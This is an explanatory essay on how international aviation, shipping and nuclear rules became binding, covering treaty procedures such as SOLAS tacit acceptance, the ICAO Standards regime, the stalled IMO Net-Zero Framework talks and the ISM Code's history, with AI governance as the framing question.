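# How aviation, nuclear and maritime rules moved from voluntary to binding, and what that suggests for AI

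## Three regimes, and what "voluntary" and "mandatory" mean in each

Governments have agreed international rules for civil aviation, merchant shipping and nuclear energy, and three organisations look after most of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for international flight, including pilots' licences and the design of aerodromes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets rules for international shipping, chiefly on safety, pollution and liability for damage. Both are agencies of the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body that reports to the UN, inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons, and advises on reactor safety. Political scientists use "regime" for such an organisation together with its treaties, technical rules and working habits.

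Some aviation, nuclear and maritime rules bind states, and others are only advice. People who work on AI governance are interested in these rules because a number of them began as advice and later became binding. In 2023, ICAO and the IAEA began to be discussed as possible models for AI policy, and Microsoft invited specialists on these and several other institutions to a workshop. In the foreword to the resulting collection, *Global Governance* (2024), two Microsoft executives concluded that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it should resemble. Examining each function separately also helps in understanding the institutions' history. The common account that voluntary standards simply mature into mandates is hard to test while "voluntary" and "mandatory" each have several meanings.

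### The founding treaties

Each organisation is based on a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. ICAO's treaty is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. According to ICAO, 52 states had signed it by 7 December 1944. Governments adopted IMO's convention in Geneva in 1948, and the IAEA's treaty, its Statute, dates from 1956.

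A signature alone seldom binds a state. Most treaties with many parties let a government sign "subject to ratification", meaning that it must later deposit a formal document confirming its consent. According to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to its treaties, the practice comes from a time of slow communications, when governments wanted to be sure their envoys had not exceeded their instructions. Many states now use the interval to pass the necessary laws. Until it ratifies, a signatory need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that missed the signing can join later by "accession". Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force and starts to bind them.

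A treaty can take years to enter into force. The Chicago Convention did not do so until April 1947, but the delegates had foreseen the delay and set up a provisional organisation to operate in the meantime. The IAEA's Statute took less than a year to enter into force, while IMO's convention took ten years.

Amending a treaty raises the same difficulty. In the older maritime conventions, an amendment took effect only after a fixed share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. IMO points out that as more states joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original treaty had needed. Aviation had a similar problem under the Paris Convention of 1919, the forerunner of the Chicago Convention. An international commission maintained eight annexes of technical rules, but a ninth, on radio communications, depended on a protocol dated June 1935 that governments never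 ratified. The commission worked on the radio annex from 1935 but never brought it into the convention, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*.

### Who enforces the rules

States almost always make, interpret and enforce international law themselves, work that a country's constitution divides among its legislature, courts and executive. International law operates "between, rather than above, states" (Ku and Diehl, 2009, *International Law*).

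ICAO cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for a poor safety record, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains. Each country writes its own regulations, which airlines must obey when they enter its airspace and airports. ICAO calls the implementation of its standards "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities".

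The Chicago Convention contains two penalties, but both apply only at the end of a procedure for settling disputes. If two states disagree about the convention and cannot negotiate a solution, either may take the matter to ICAO's Council, a body of 36 states. Either may then appeal the Council's decision to a court or an arbitral tribunal. If the Council finds that an airline is defying the final ruling, member states must bar it from their airspace. Under the convention text that ICAO publishes, the Assembly "shall suspend" the voting power of a state in default, though ICAO writes in a plain-language answer to the public that states "may" do so. Another state has to bring a case before either penalty can apply, so missing a standard does not trigger one by itself.

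IMO is in much the same position and says it "has no powers to enforce conventions". Enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, which sets the penalties for its own ships. A port state, the country whose harbour a foreign ship enters, has a narrower power. Its officers normally accept the ship's certificates as proof of good condition. But the main ship-safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires them to stop the ship from sailing if they have "clear grounds" for believing that it does not match its certificates. The ship must stay until it can sail without danger to those on board. IMO itself judges compliance in one area. Since February 1997 it has had authority to vet how governments train, examine and certify seafarers, and its Maritime Safety Committee decides whether each country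 meets the relevant convention.

The IAEA goes further than either, because it employs inspectors who enter nuclear sites and check a state's records of its nuclear material. But it cannot force a state to comply. If its Board of Governors finds a state in breach, the board can withdraw the agency's assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions come from governments.

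### Hard law and soft law

Lawyers call binding rules "hard law". In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, a paper on AI governance, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen define "soft law" as norms, codes of conduct, principles, standards or guidelines that are not binding and cannot be enforced the way hard law can. They add that such rules can still carry non-legal pressure.

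The line between voluntary and mandatory rules is not always clear. In a 2000 article, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed three scales: obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it). Law is hard when it scores high on all three and becomes softer as any of them weakens. A treaty can bind its parties but be so vague that they can do almost as they like. It can also be binding and precise, but with nobody authorized to judge a breach.

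Some lawyers, Jan Klabbers among them, reject the idea that law can be "more or less binding". Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, think both sides have a point, because a judge has to decide whether a rule binds or not, whereas negotiators drafting one can make it firmer or looser in many ways. The judge's question is more useful for dating when a rule became compulsory. On that view, a rule is binding if international law obliges a state to follow it, however weak the enforcement.

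ICAO manages more than 12,000 "Standards and Recommended Practices" across 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and accompanying procedures. In *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, the ICAO Council defines the two terms for member states in almost the same words. Both cover any specification for physical characteristics, equipment, performance, personnel or procedure. Uniform application of a Standard is "necessary" and states "will conform", though a state that finds this impossible must notify the Council. For a Recommended Practice, uniformity is "desirable" and states "will endeavour to conform". A Recommended Practice may be as exact as a Standard, so the level of technical detail doesn't show whether a rule is binding.

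Abbott and Snidal, whose argument Shaffer and Pollack summarise, give three main reasons why governments that want a rule settle for a voluntary one. First, binding rules are harder to agree on. Governments bargain long and hard over a text that will bind them, and a legislature may have to approve the result. Agreement gets harder as more states take part and as the gains are split more unevenly. Second, when nobody knows yet which rule will work, a non-binding one lets states learn and revise. Third, a binding rule limits a government's sovereignty, especially when it comes with an outside judge or inspector, and governments resist that in sensitive fields.

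Hard law also has advantages. Breaking a binding promise damages a state's reputation more than breaking a voluntary one, and people can invoke a treaty against their own government once it is written into national law. States therefore tend to accept the drawbacks of hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating is both tempting and harmful, which is more true of nuclear material than of runway lighting.

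Soft law does not necessarily become binding over time. Abbott and Snidal write that it is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization", but that often "it is preferable on its own terms". Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of the first, because governments adopted it without binding force before they negotiated treaties on the subject. Shaffer and Pollack add that states may promote soft rules to undermine binding ones they dislike. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. They expect hard and soft law to build on each other where powerful states agree, and to conflict where those states disagree over who gains.

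### Four things that can be voluntary

A regime can be voluntary or mandatory for a state in four respects: joining it, following its technical rules, allowing inspections, and facing consequences for failing to comply. It can be voluntary in some of these respects and mandatory in others.

No state has to join any of the three organisations, and joining one does not bind a state to every related treaty. A member of IMO chooses which of its more than 50 conventions and agreements to ratify. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection.

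Inspection needs a separate entry because a duty to follow a rule does not by itself include a duty to let outsiders check. Inspections also differ in what they cover. IAEA inspectors examine material and facilities, while port officers examine ships. ICAO and IMO audit governments, checking whether a state has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise its own airlines or fleet.

| | Aviation (ICAO) | Shipping (IMO) | Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) |
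|---|---|---|---|
| **Joining** | Voluntary; 193 states are members | Voluntary, and a separate choice for each convention | Voluntary, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards |
| **Following the technical rules** | Standards bind, with a right to report a difference; Recommended Practices are advice | Treaty rules bind the parties; a recommended code binds only once a treaty clause requires it | Accounting and reporting rules bind once a safeguards agreement is in force; wider access under the Additional Protocol is optional |
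| **Being inspected** | Audits of governments began as voluntary and are now compulsory | Foreign ships must submit to port inspection; audits of governments began as voluntary and are now compulsory | Compulsory for the material that an agreement covers |
| **Consequence for failure** | Loss of votes or an airspace ban, but only after a dispute ruling; other states may act on their own | Penalties from the flag state; detention by the port state | Loss of IAEA assistance; a report to the Security Council; suppliers may stop sales |

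Aviation's duty to follow a Standard or report a difference was in the Chicago Convention, which states signed in 1944, and it took effect with the treaty in April 1947. In between, for less than two years, a provisional organisation could issue only "recommendations" for states to adopt into their national regulations. As ICAO describes it, these were to take the title of international standards once the convention came into effect, so the change depended on ratification and not on how well the recommendations had worked. Aviation's standards therefore did not start as voluntary rules that were gradually tightened into mandates. Audits of governments did start as voluntary, about half a century later.

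Nuclear safeguards also fit poorly with the idea that voluntary rules became binding. They began as a condition of sale. In the 1950s, a government that supplied a reactor or its fuel insisted on the right to check what the buyer did with it. The buyer could refuse and go without, but this choice had little in common with adopting a recommended standard because it is useful.

Shipping comes closest to moving from voluntary to binding rules, but its binding treaties came before its voluntary codes. When IMO began work in 1958, it took over conventions that already bound their parties, including the SOLAS convention of 1948 and a 1954 treaty on oil pollution. It then issued recommended codes alongside them. Its 1965 code for carrying dangerous goods, for example, began as a recommendation, and an amendment to SOLAS made it compulsory in 2004. The states concerned could do this without negotiating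 a new treaty because they had long since ratified one they could amend.

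## How a technical change binds a state that never signed it

Engineers change ships and aircraft faster than governments ratify treaties, so a treaty full of technical rules goes out of date unless governments can amend it easily. IMO learned this from SOLAS, the ship-safety treaty, which governments had negotiated four times by 1960. The UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* dates the versions to 1914, 1929, 1948 and 1960. The 1960 version was IMO's first major task and entered into force on 26 May 1965. Governments intended to keep it up to date with periodic amendments instead of writing a fifth treaty.

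Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. Each needed formal acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and according to IMO none received enough to enter into force. Governments probably delayed because accepting an amendment took work at home, sometimes including new legislation, and they lost nothing by putting it off. Hostility to the amendments is an unlikely explanation, since governments had voted for them.

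In 1974 governments adopted a fifth SOLAS treaty, which contained the earlier amendments that had not yet entered into force and a new procedure for making later ones. But SOLAS 1974 itself had to be ratified in the ordinary way, and it entered into force only in May 1980. A rule that governments first agreed in 1966 could therefore take fourteen years to become binding.

### Counting objections instead of acceptances

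The new procedure is called tacit acceptance. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Under SOLAS 1974 it works like this:

1. **Adoption.** IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to SOLAS may take part, including any that does not belong to IMO. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting.
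2. **Notification.** IMO sends the adopted text to all the parties, which starts the clock.
3. **Objection period.** Parties have two years to object. The committee can choose a different period, but never less than one year.
4. **The count.** The amendment fails if more than one third of the parties object. It also fails if the objectors, however few, have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage in their fleets. Otherwise it counts as accepted.
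5. **Entry into force.** Six months later the amendment binds every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn the objection.

Much depends on how silence is counted. Suppose a treaty has 168 parties. Forty write to accept an amendment, 28 write to object, and 100 never reply.

| | SOLAS 1960 rule | SOLAS 1974 rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What IMO counts** | Acceptances | Objections |
| **Threshold** | 112 acceptances to pass | 57 objections to block, or objectors with half of world tonnage |
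| **Replies that count** | 40 | 28 |
| **Effect of the 100 silent states** | The same as refusing | The same as accepting |
| **Result** | Fails, 72 acceptances short | Passes, if the 28 objectors have less than half of world tonnage |

The amendment and the opinions of the 168 governments are the same in both columns, but the amendment binds no states under the 1960 rule and 140 under the 1974 rule.

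The tonnage test protects states with large fleets, which would bear most of the cost of a new rule. Ship registration is very uneven, so a few big registries could in principle block an amendment that nearly every other state wanted. The test counts a ship towards the state whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives.

The 100 silent states have not signed the amendment, but when they ratified SOLAS 1974 they agreed that later changes to the technical rules would bind them unless they objected. Changes to the treaty's main articles, and to the annex's first chapter, which covers general provisions on surveys and certificates, still need explicit acceptance from two thirds of the parties. A practical weakness of advance consent is that a small maritime administration may stay silent because nobody there has read an amendment, rather than because it has studied and approved it. The amendment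 binds the state either way, even if the state lacks the staff to apply it.

Even so, amendments began to take effect much faster. IMO reports that they now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. IMO later used the same procedure to make whole recommended codes compulsory.

Governments intended the 1966 to 1973 amendments to SOLAS 1960 to be binding from the outset, but the acceptance procedure prevented this, and it took a new treaty to make them binding. This history fits poorly with the idea that rules become binding once states have tried them voluntarily and come to trust them.

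### How aviation does it

Governments gave aviation a faster procedure half a century earlier. Under the Paris Convention of 1919, the technical annexes had the same legal force as the treaty itself. Article 34 allowed the international commission to amend most of them with three quarters of all the votes its members could cast. An amendment took effect as soon as the commission had notified the parties. There was no objection period and no right to opt out, so a state could vote against a change and still have to obey it. The commission could not use this power to add the radio annex or to bind states outside the convention, such as the United States, which signed it but never ratified it.

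The negotiators in Chicago in 1944 chose something looser. Three articles of the Chicago Convention do most of the work.

Article 37 gives each state a general duty to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its regulations and practices. It also requires ICAO to adopt Standards and Recommended Practices on eleven listed subjects, including airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and log books, and on other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency as they come up.

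Article 90 governs how an annex or an amendment takes effect. The ICAO Council must adopt it by two thirds, which means 24 votes on a Council of 36. ICAO then submits the text to all its member states. It becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of the members register their disapproval. A majority of the 193 members is 97, so the 28 objectors in the shipping example would need another 69 states to join them. The size of their aircraft fleets would not matter, because Article 90 has no equivalent of the tonnage test. In practice the Council also sets a later date from which states are to apply the new text, so that regulators and airlines have time to prepare.

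Article 38 lets a state depart from a Standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When a Standard is amended, a state that does not change its own regulations to match has sixty days to notify ICAO or say what it plans to do. ICAO must then inform every other state. The state judges for itself whether compliance is impracticable, and nobody has to approve its reasons.

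It is harder for states to block a rule for everyone in aviation than in shipping, but easier for a single state to depart from it. A state that objects to a SOLAS amendment has to do so before a deadline, whereas an aviation regulator that discovers a difficulty years later can still file a difference. Other countries do not have to accept the result, and may refuse flights from a state whose certificates fall below the minimum standards.

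| Treaty | Who adopts a technical change | What can stop it after adoption | How one state can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris, 1919** | The commission, by three quarters of all possible votes | Nothing | It cannot |
| **Chicago, 1944** | The ICAO Council, by two thirds | Disapproval by a majority of member states | By notifying a difference, except over the high seas |
| **SOLAS, 1960** | IMO's members, by two thirds | Too few acceptances: two thirds of the parties must accept | By not accepting |
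| **SOLAS, 1974** | The parties voting in committee, by two thirds | Objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | By objecting in time |

The table, read in date order, shows no steady movement from voluntary to binding. Aviation's procedure became less strict between 1919 and 1944, while shipping's became stricter between 1960 and 1974, though a state can still object to a change.

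Article 38 works only if states report their differences, but many notify ICAO late, incompletely or not at all. ICAO's auditors have repeatedly found governments with no procedure for comparing their own regulations with the Standards, and without that comparison a government cannot know which differences to report. ICAO has built an online system to make filing easier, but an absence of notified differences can still mean either that a country follows the Standard in full or that nobody there has checked. This matters to foreign airlines because their crews may assume that an airport's markings or a controller's procedures match the annex. A long list of differences, such as the one the United States publishes, may be a sign that the regulator takes the duty seriously.

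A state can notify a difference from ICAO's Rules of the Air for its own airspace, but not for the high seas. Article 12 provides that the rules in force there "shall be those established under this Convention", and the ICAO Council has determined that these are the Rules of the Air in Annex 2, which cover matters such as right of way and cruising levels. An aircraft over the open ocean must therefore follow Annex 2 as written, whatever differences its state of registry has notified. No country has sovereignty there to justify a local variation, and two aircraft following different right-of-way rules could collide. Aviation kept something close to the Paris system for this one set of rules. A Council vote can bind a state that opposed it, unless a majority of all members disapprove.

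### The Net-Zero Framework and the attempt to switch procedures

Most IMO amendments cause little controversy, and for half a century the way they took effect caused little either. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes tacit acceptance as the norm for changes to SOLAS and to MARPOL, IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships. In October 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia challenged that norm while trying to stop the Net-Zero Framework, a proposal to make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions.

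The framework is a climate measure, not a safety rule, and it would collect money, which amendments to technical annexes usually do not. It is therefore weak evidence of how governments would receive a new requirement for lifeboats or fire doors. It is better evidence of what a powerful government can do to the amendment procedure when it strongly opposes a rule.

In 2023 IMO's members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions from shipping "by or around 2050", but the goal placed no duty on individual ships. The framework would create such duties by amending MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) explains that the framework would apply to the large ships that produce 85 percent of the industry's emissions, and would set a lower and a higher standard for the cleanliness of their fuel. Both standards would rise every year and count emissions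 from producing the fuel as well as burning it. A ship that fell short of the higher standard would pay a fixed fee on the shortfall into a fund run by IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. Ships that beat the higher standard would earn credits to sell to the worst performers. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries pay for the transition, though some researchers doubt that the fees would cover even the rewards.

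IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025 with 63 delegations in favour. American diplomats had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed it. BIMCO thought the support unimpressive even then, because many states that had held strong views abstained. Approval only put the text into circulation, and the committee had to adopt it in a second vote, at an extraordinary session that October, for it to become part of the treaty.

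MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure resembles that of SOLAS. An amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors have half of the world's tonnage. The period for objections lasts at least ten months, and the amendment enters into force six months after it ends. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* gives the wait from adoption as ten months, which covers only the objection period, while BIMCO's figure of sixteen months covers both.

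MARPOL also allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. Two days before the expected vote, the United States asked the committee to do so. Bloomberg (2025) reported that governments would then have had to opt in formally after the vote. The framework would have needed written acceptances from two thirds of the parties, essentially the same rule that had prevented every amendment to SOLAS 1960 from entering into force.

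The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that explicit acceptance, the slower procedure, suited a proposal that divided the membership and might raise the cost of trade. The American delegation accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and EU states led the defence of tacit acceptance, IMO's usual practice, and most countries that spoke agreed. India called it crucial, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China, which had supported the framework a day earlier, appeared to favour explicit acceptance. Supporters also feared that abandoning the usual practice here would put later amendments on other subjects at risk, and they pointed out that nobody had questioned the procedure until that week.

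BIMCO raised a more practical problem with explicit acceptance. The drafters had set fixed starting dates for the requirements, the first falling just after the sixteen months would have ended. Under explicit acceptance, the framework might never have entered into force, or might have done so years later, when some of those dates could already have passed.

The American argument has some merit. Silence is a reasonable sign of consent to a new specification for fire pumps, but a weaker one when governments are openly split over a worldwide charge. Under tacit acceptance, though, opponents could still have blocked the framework after adoption by gathering objections from a third of the parties, or from states with half of the tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, they would not have needed to gather objections, because every government that did nothing would have counted against the framework.

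The committee never voted on the question. Its chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, said that the majority favoured the existing practice and passed the matter to a drafting group. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn, and on 17 October the committee agreed to postpone its decision for a year. The vote to postpone was 57 to 49, excluding abstentions and absent delegations, according to The Waterways Journal's *IMO Delays Net Zero Framework Vote* (2025). Many supporters blamed behind-the-scenes pressure from the United States and Saudi Arabia, but the article also describes broad opposition and concern among delegates who spoke on the open floor.

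Adoption would have needed two thirds of the parties voting, but adjourning needed only a simple majority. Opponents therefore did not need to test whether they could meet either blocking threshold. Tacit acceptance lets an amendment take effect even if some governments take no action, but it applies only after adoption, and the committee had not adopted this text.

### A voluntary alternative, and another year's delay

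In March 2026 the United States asked IMO to drop the Net-Zero Framework. Its submission, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026), ruled out any tax, levy or multilateral fund. It also asked for explicit acceptance of any replacement, because tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". The United States also backed a proposal from Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates, according to ENGINE's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Nearly 100 delegations spoke at the Marine Environment Protection Committee's spring session. The committee agreed to let states submit changes to the draft it had approved a year earlier, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026).

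The American alternative became clearer in November, when Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, gave four conditions in a speech. Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026) summarises them. She said any measure should accept all fuel technologies, including liquefied natural gas and biofuels. It should have a single target for emissions intensity, which IMO would review by 2035 in light of fuel availability and price. Compliance should be voluntary, with no mandatory payments, and there should be no central fund under IMO. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) adds that an American submission proposed a voluntary reward mechanism.

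The United States was asking IMO to replace a draft binding rule with a recommendation, a target that ships could choose whether to meet. The common account predicts the opposite change, from voluntary to binding.

The United States says it objects to the cost and to a global tax. DiBella's agency estimates that the framework would cost shipping between $53 billion and $265 billion a year, and expects businesses and consumers to end up paying. Zaritsky and Patrick put the cost to Americans at about $15 a person a year by 2030, and argue that Washington objects less to the expense than to a tax that the US Treasury would neither collect nor spend. They also see a commercial interest. Few American shipowners or clean-fuel producers would gain from the framework's rewards, but the United States is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas and would benefit from a rule that counted the fuel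 towards compliance.

Some governments dispute that MARPOL can be the basis for a charge. Several delegations argued in November 2026 that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). BIMCO reports that IMO's legal division had earlier advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this purpose if they decided to. The objection matters beyond this case because states that ratify a treaty with an easy amendment procedure will want to know how far others can extend its scope.

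Supporters want a binding rule mainly because investment in ships and fuels is slow to pay off. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, argues in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that with each year of delay, owners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, also wants certainty, and one global measure instead of separate regional charges. Pacific island states had asked for a flat levy on all emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise.

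Most of the governments that spoke in late November still supported the April 2025 design, according to a summary by University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But the US delegation told the meeting that the countermeasures it had announced in October 2025, including sanctions and visa restrictions, remained available, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that DiBella then told the *Financial Times* she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal. Flag states are an obvious target for such threats because objections from enough of the large registries could defeat an amendment on tonnage alone.

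The extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. Instead, IMO extended the committee's ordinary meeting into that day. This ruled out a vote, because governments had circulated the framework for adoption at the extraordinary session only. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the choice. According to Gao, he believes that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification.

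The committee left London with an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a single line of targets would replace the two standards at first, then split into two at some later, unspecified date. Companies could also comply by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief reports that the closing plenary approved the outline, but this meant accepting it as the basis for negotiation. Dominguez told delegates that "it is not agreed text", according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

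A working group will meet from 31 March to 6 April 2027, and the committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April. The committee will meet again from 11 to 14 October, and if it agrees, the extraordinary session could resume on 15 October. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than governments first planned, and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030.

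Those dates depend on the procedure, which the committee has yet to vote on. If it adopted a text on 15 October 2027 under tacit acceptance, the minimum wait of sixteen months would end in February 2029. Under explicit acceptance, the date could not be calculated in advance, because the text would enter into force only after two thirds of the parties had sent in their acceptances, which might never happen.

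## How a recommended code becomes compulsory

Many of IMO's technical rules begin as recommended codes, unlike the Net-Zero Framework, which IMO drafted as a binding rule from the start. Some of these codes later become compulsory through incorporation by reference. The parties to a treaty add a short clause requiring ships to comply with the code, which remains a separate document.

In the usual account, a committee first drafts the code as advice, with "should" in nearly every sentence. After shipowners and governments have used it for some years, the committee corrects what did not work, changes "should" to "shall" and proposes a SOLAS amendment that refers to the code and takes effect by tacit acceptance. By then governments have settled most of the technical arguments, and they vote on a page or two of treaty text instead of a whole manual.

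The best-known example, the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, departs from this sequence in several places.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the safety management code

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with 459 passengers and 80 crew, according to UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The crew had not closed the bow doors, which vehicles use to drive aboard. Water poured in, the ship capsized just outside the harbour, and 193 people died. Britain told IMO that it had found no fundamental fault in the design. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the company's managers as well as the crew. IMO's *Safety management* quotes his description of their failings as "the disease of sloppiness".

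SOLAS had no remedy for that, because its rules covered ships, not the offices that run them. The ISM Code fills the gap. IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* describes the code as having "evolved" out of voluntary guidelines, which IMO adopted in 1989, revised in 1991 and replaced with the code in 1993. A SOLAS amendment made the code mandatory on 1 July 1998. But Sharma's (2025) *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* traces the negotiations through IMO's own records, in which a proposal for a binding rule came before any of the guidelines.

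Britain made that proposal in December 1987, nine months after the sinking. It wanted a new SOLAS chapter requiring every car ferry company to keep operating manuals on board and name a person ashore to monitor the safety of its ships. The United States and the Soviet Union suggested extending the idea to all ships. But a working group thought that shipping companies differed too much for one arrangement to suit them all, and INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, doubted that anyone needed new regulations. In October 1988 the Maritime Safety Committee decided that the British chapter was premature, though Britain had already put the requirements into its own law. The guidelines that IMO's Assembly adopted a year later left out the named person, over the objections of Britain, Canada and an international trade union confederation.

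Governments therefore adopted the voluntary guidelines as a fallback after a binding proposal failed, not as a trial run for a binding rule.

Opinion changed after April 1990, when a fire on another ferry, the *Scandinavian Star*, killed 159 people. The following month, Norway told the committee that its internal review had shown that the guidelines needed to be mandatory. The official investigators agreed, and added that flag states should verify compliance. They also reported British officials' complaint that other countries had largely treated the lessons of the *Herald* as a British matter. In 1991 the Nordic countries proposed a new SOLAS chapter, and IMO revised the guidelines to include the person ashore.

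Sharma concludes that the fire did more than the *Herald* disaster to make the rules binding, which fits the timing. Experience with voluntary standards also played some part. The Nordic countries pointed out that many shipping companies were already adopting the ISO 9000 quality management standards, and that IMO's guidelines looked inadequate by comparison.

Japan and Greece objected in 1992 that SOLAS dealt with ships, so rules about companies didn't belong in it. Greece also asked how a flag state could certify a company based in another country, a common situation in shipping. The drafters answered with two certificates. A "document of compliance" covers the company, and the government of the country where the company does business may issue it on the flag state's behalf. A "safety management certificate" covers each ship. In December 1992 the committee agreed to apply the code voluntarily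 at first, with the aim of eventually making it mandatory in steps.

The code, which IMO's Assembly adopted in *Resolution A.741(18)* (1993), is short and general. Under the code, every company should run a safety management system with written procedures for safe operation, emergencies and accident reports, defined lines of authority between ship and shore, and internal audits. At least one person ashore should have direct access to the highest level of management. The master keeps overriding authority on safety and pollution. The preamble explains that the wording is general because no two shipping companies are the same, the same argument opponents had used against Britain's proposal in 1988.

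In the same resolution, the Assembly noted that the committee was already preparing a binding version, and urged governments to apply the code by 1 June 1998. Denmark then sent the draft treaty chapter to a SOLAS conference without the usual committee review. Only 11 of the 23 countries in the drafting group had commented on it. The conference adopted the chapter in May 1994, six months after the Assembly had adopted the code, which was far too soon to know how well the code worked. Governments had already decided to make the code binding, and the voluntary period gave companies time to prepare.

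### What the treaty clause does

The ISM Code still uses "should" throughout, but chapter IX of SOLAS provides that the company and the ship "shall comply" with it and that its requirements are to be treated as mandatory. Whether a code says "should" or "shall" is therefore a poor guide to its legal force. A reader has to check whether a treaty refers to the code, and in what words.

Those words also determine what happens when IMO changes the code. According to the treaty text in IMO's *ISM Code*, Chapter IX refers to the code "as may be amended by the Organization", on condition that amendments go through the SOLAS amendment procedure. Parties can therefore object to a change in the code just as they can to any other technical change. A reference to the 1993 text alone would have required a new clause for every improvement, while a reference to whatever IMO currently recommended would have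 let a simple resolution create new duties.

Chapter IX took effect in two stages. Passenger ships, tankers, gas carriers and bulk carriers had to comply from 1 July 1998, and other cargo ships and mobile offshore drilling units from 1 July 2002. For cargo ships, the rules apply from 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, according to Skuld's *ISM compliance for tanker vessels* (2015). The Assembly had listed offshore units among its priorities in 1993, but the treaty gave them the later date.

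The ferry *Estonia* sank in September 1994, four months after the conference had adopted chapter IX, so the marine insurer Skuld is wrong to name its loss as one of the code's origins. The disaster did bring forward the date the code became compulsory in Europe. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3051/95* (1995) required car ferries serving EU ports to meet the code from July 1996, two years before SOLAS did.

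### Thirty-eight years for dangerous goods, fourteen for polar waters

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code of 1965 tells shippers how to classify, pack, label and stow explosives, acids, gases and similar cargoes. It was a recommendation until January 2004, when it became compulsory. This was a smaller change than it might seem, because SOLAS already contained general duties on dangerous cargo and many countries had long required shippers to follow the code under their own law. For the compulsory edition, the drafters revised the wording to use "shall" for duties and "should" for advice. Some provisions, including those on training, stayed advisory at first.

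IMO now updates this code every two years, and each update has a short voluntary period. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the May 2026 amendments, which cover batteries and electric vehicles among other things, are optional from 1 January 2027 and binding from 1 January 2028. During 2027, a shipper can lawfully package goods under either the old or the new rules.

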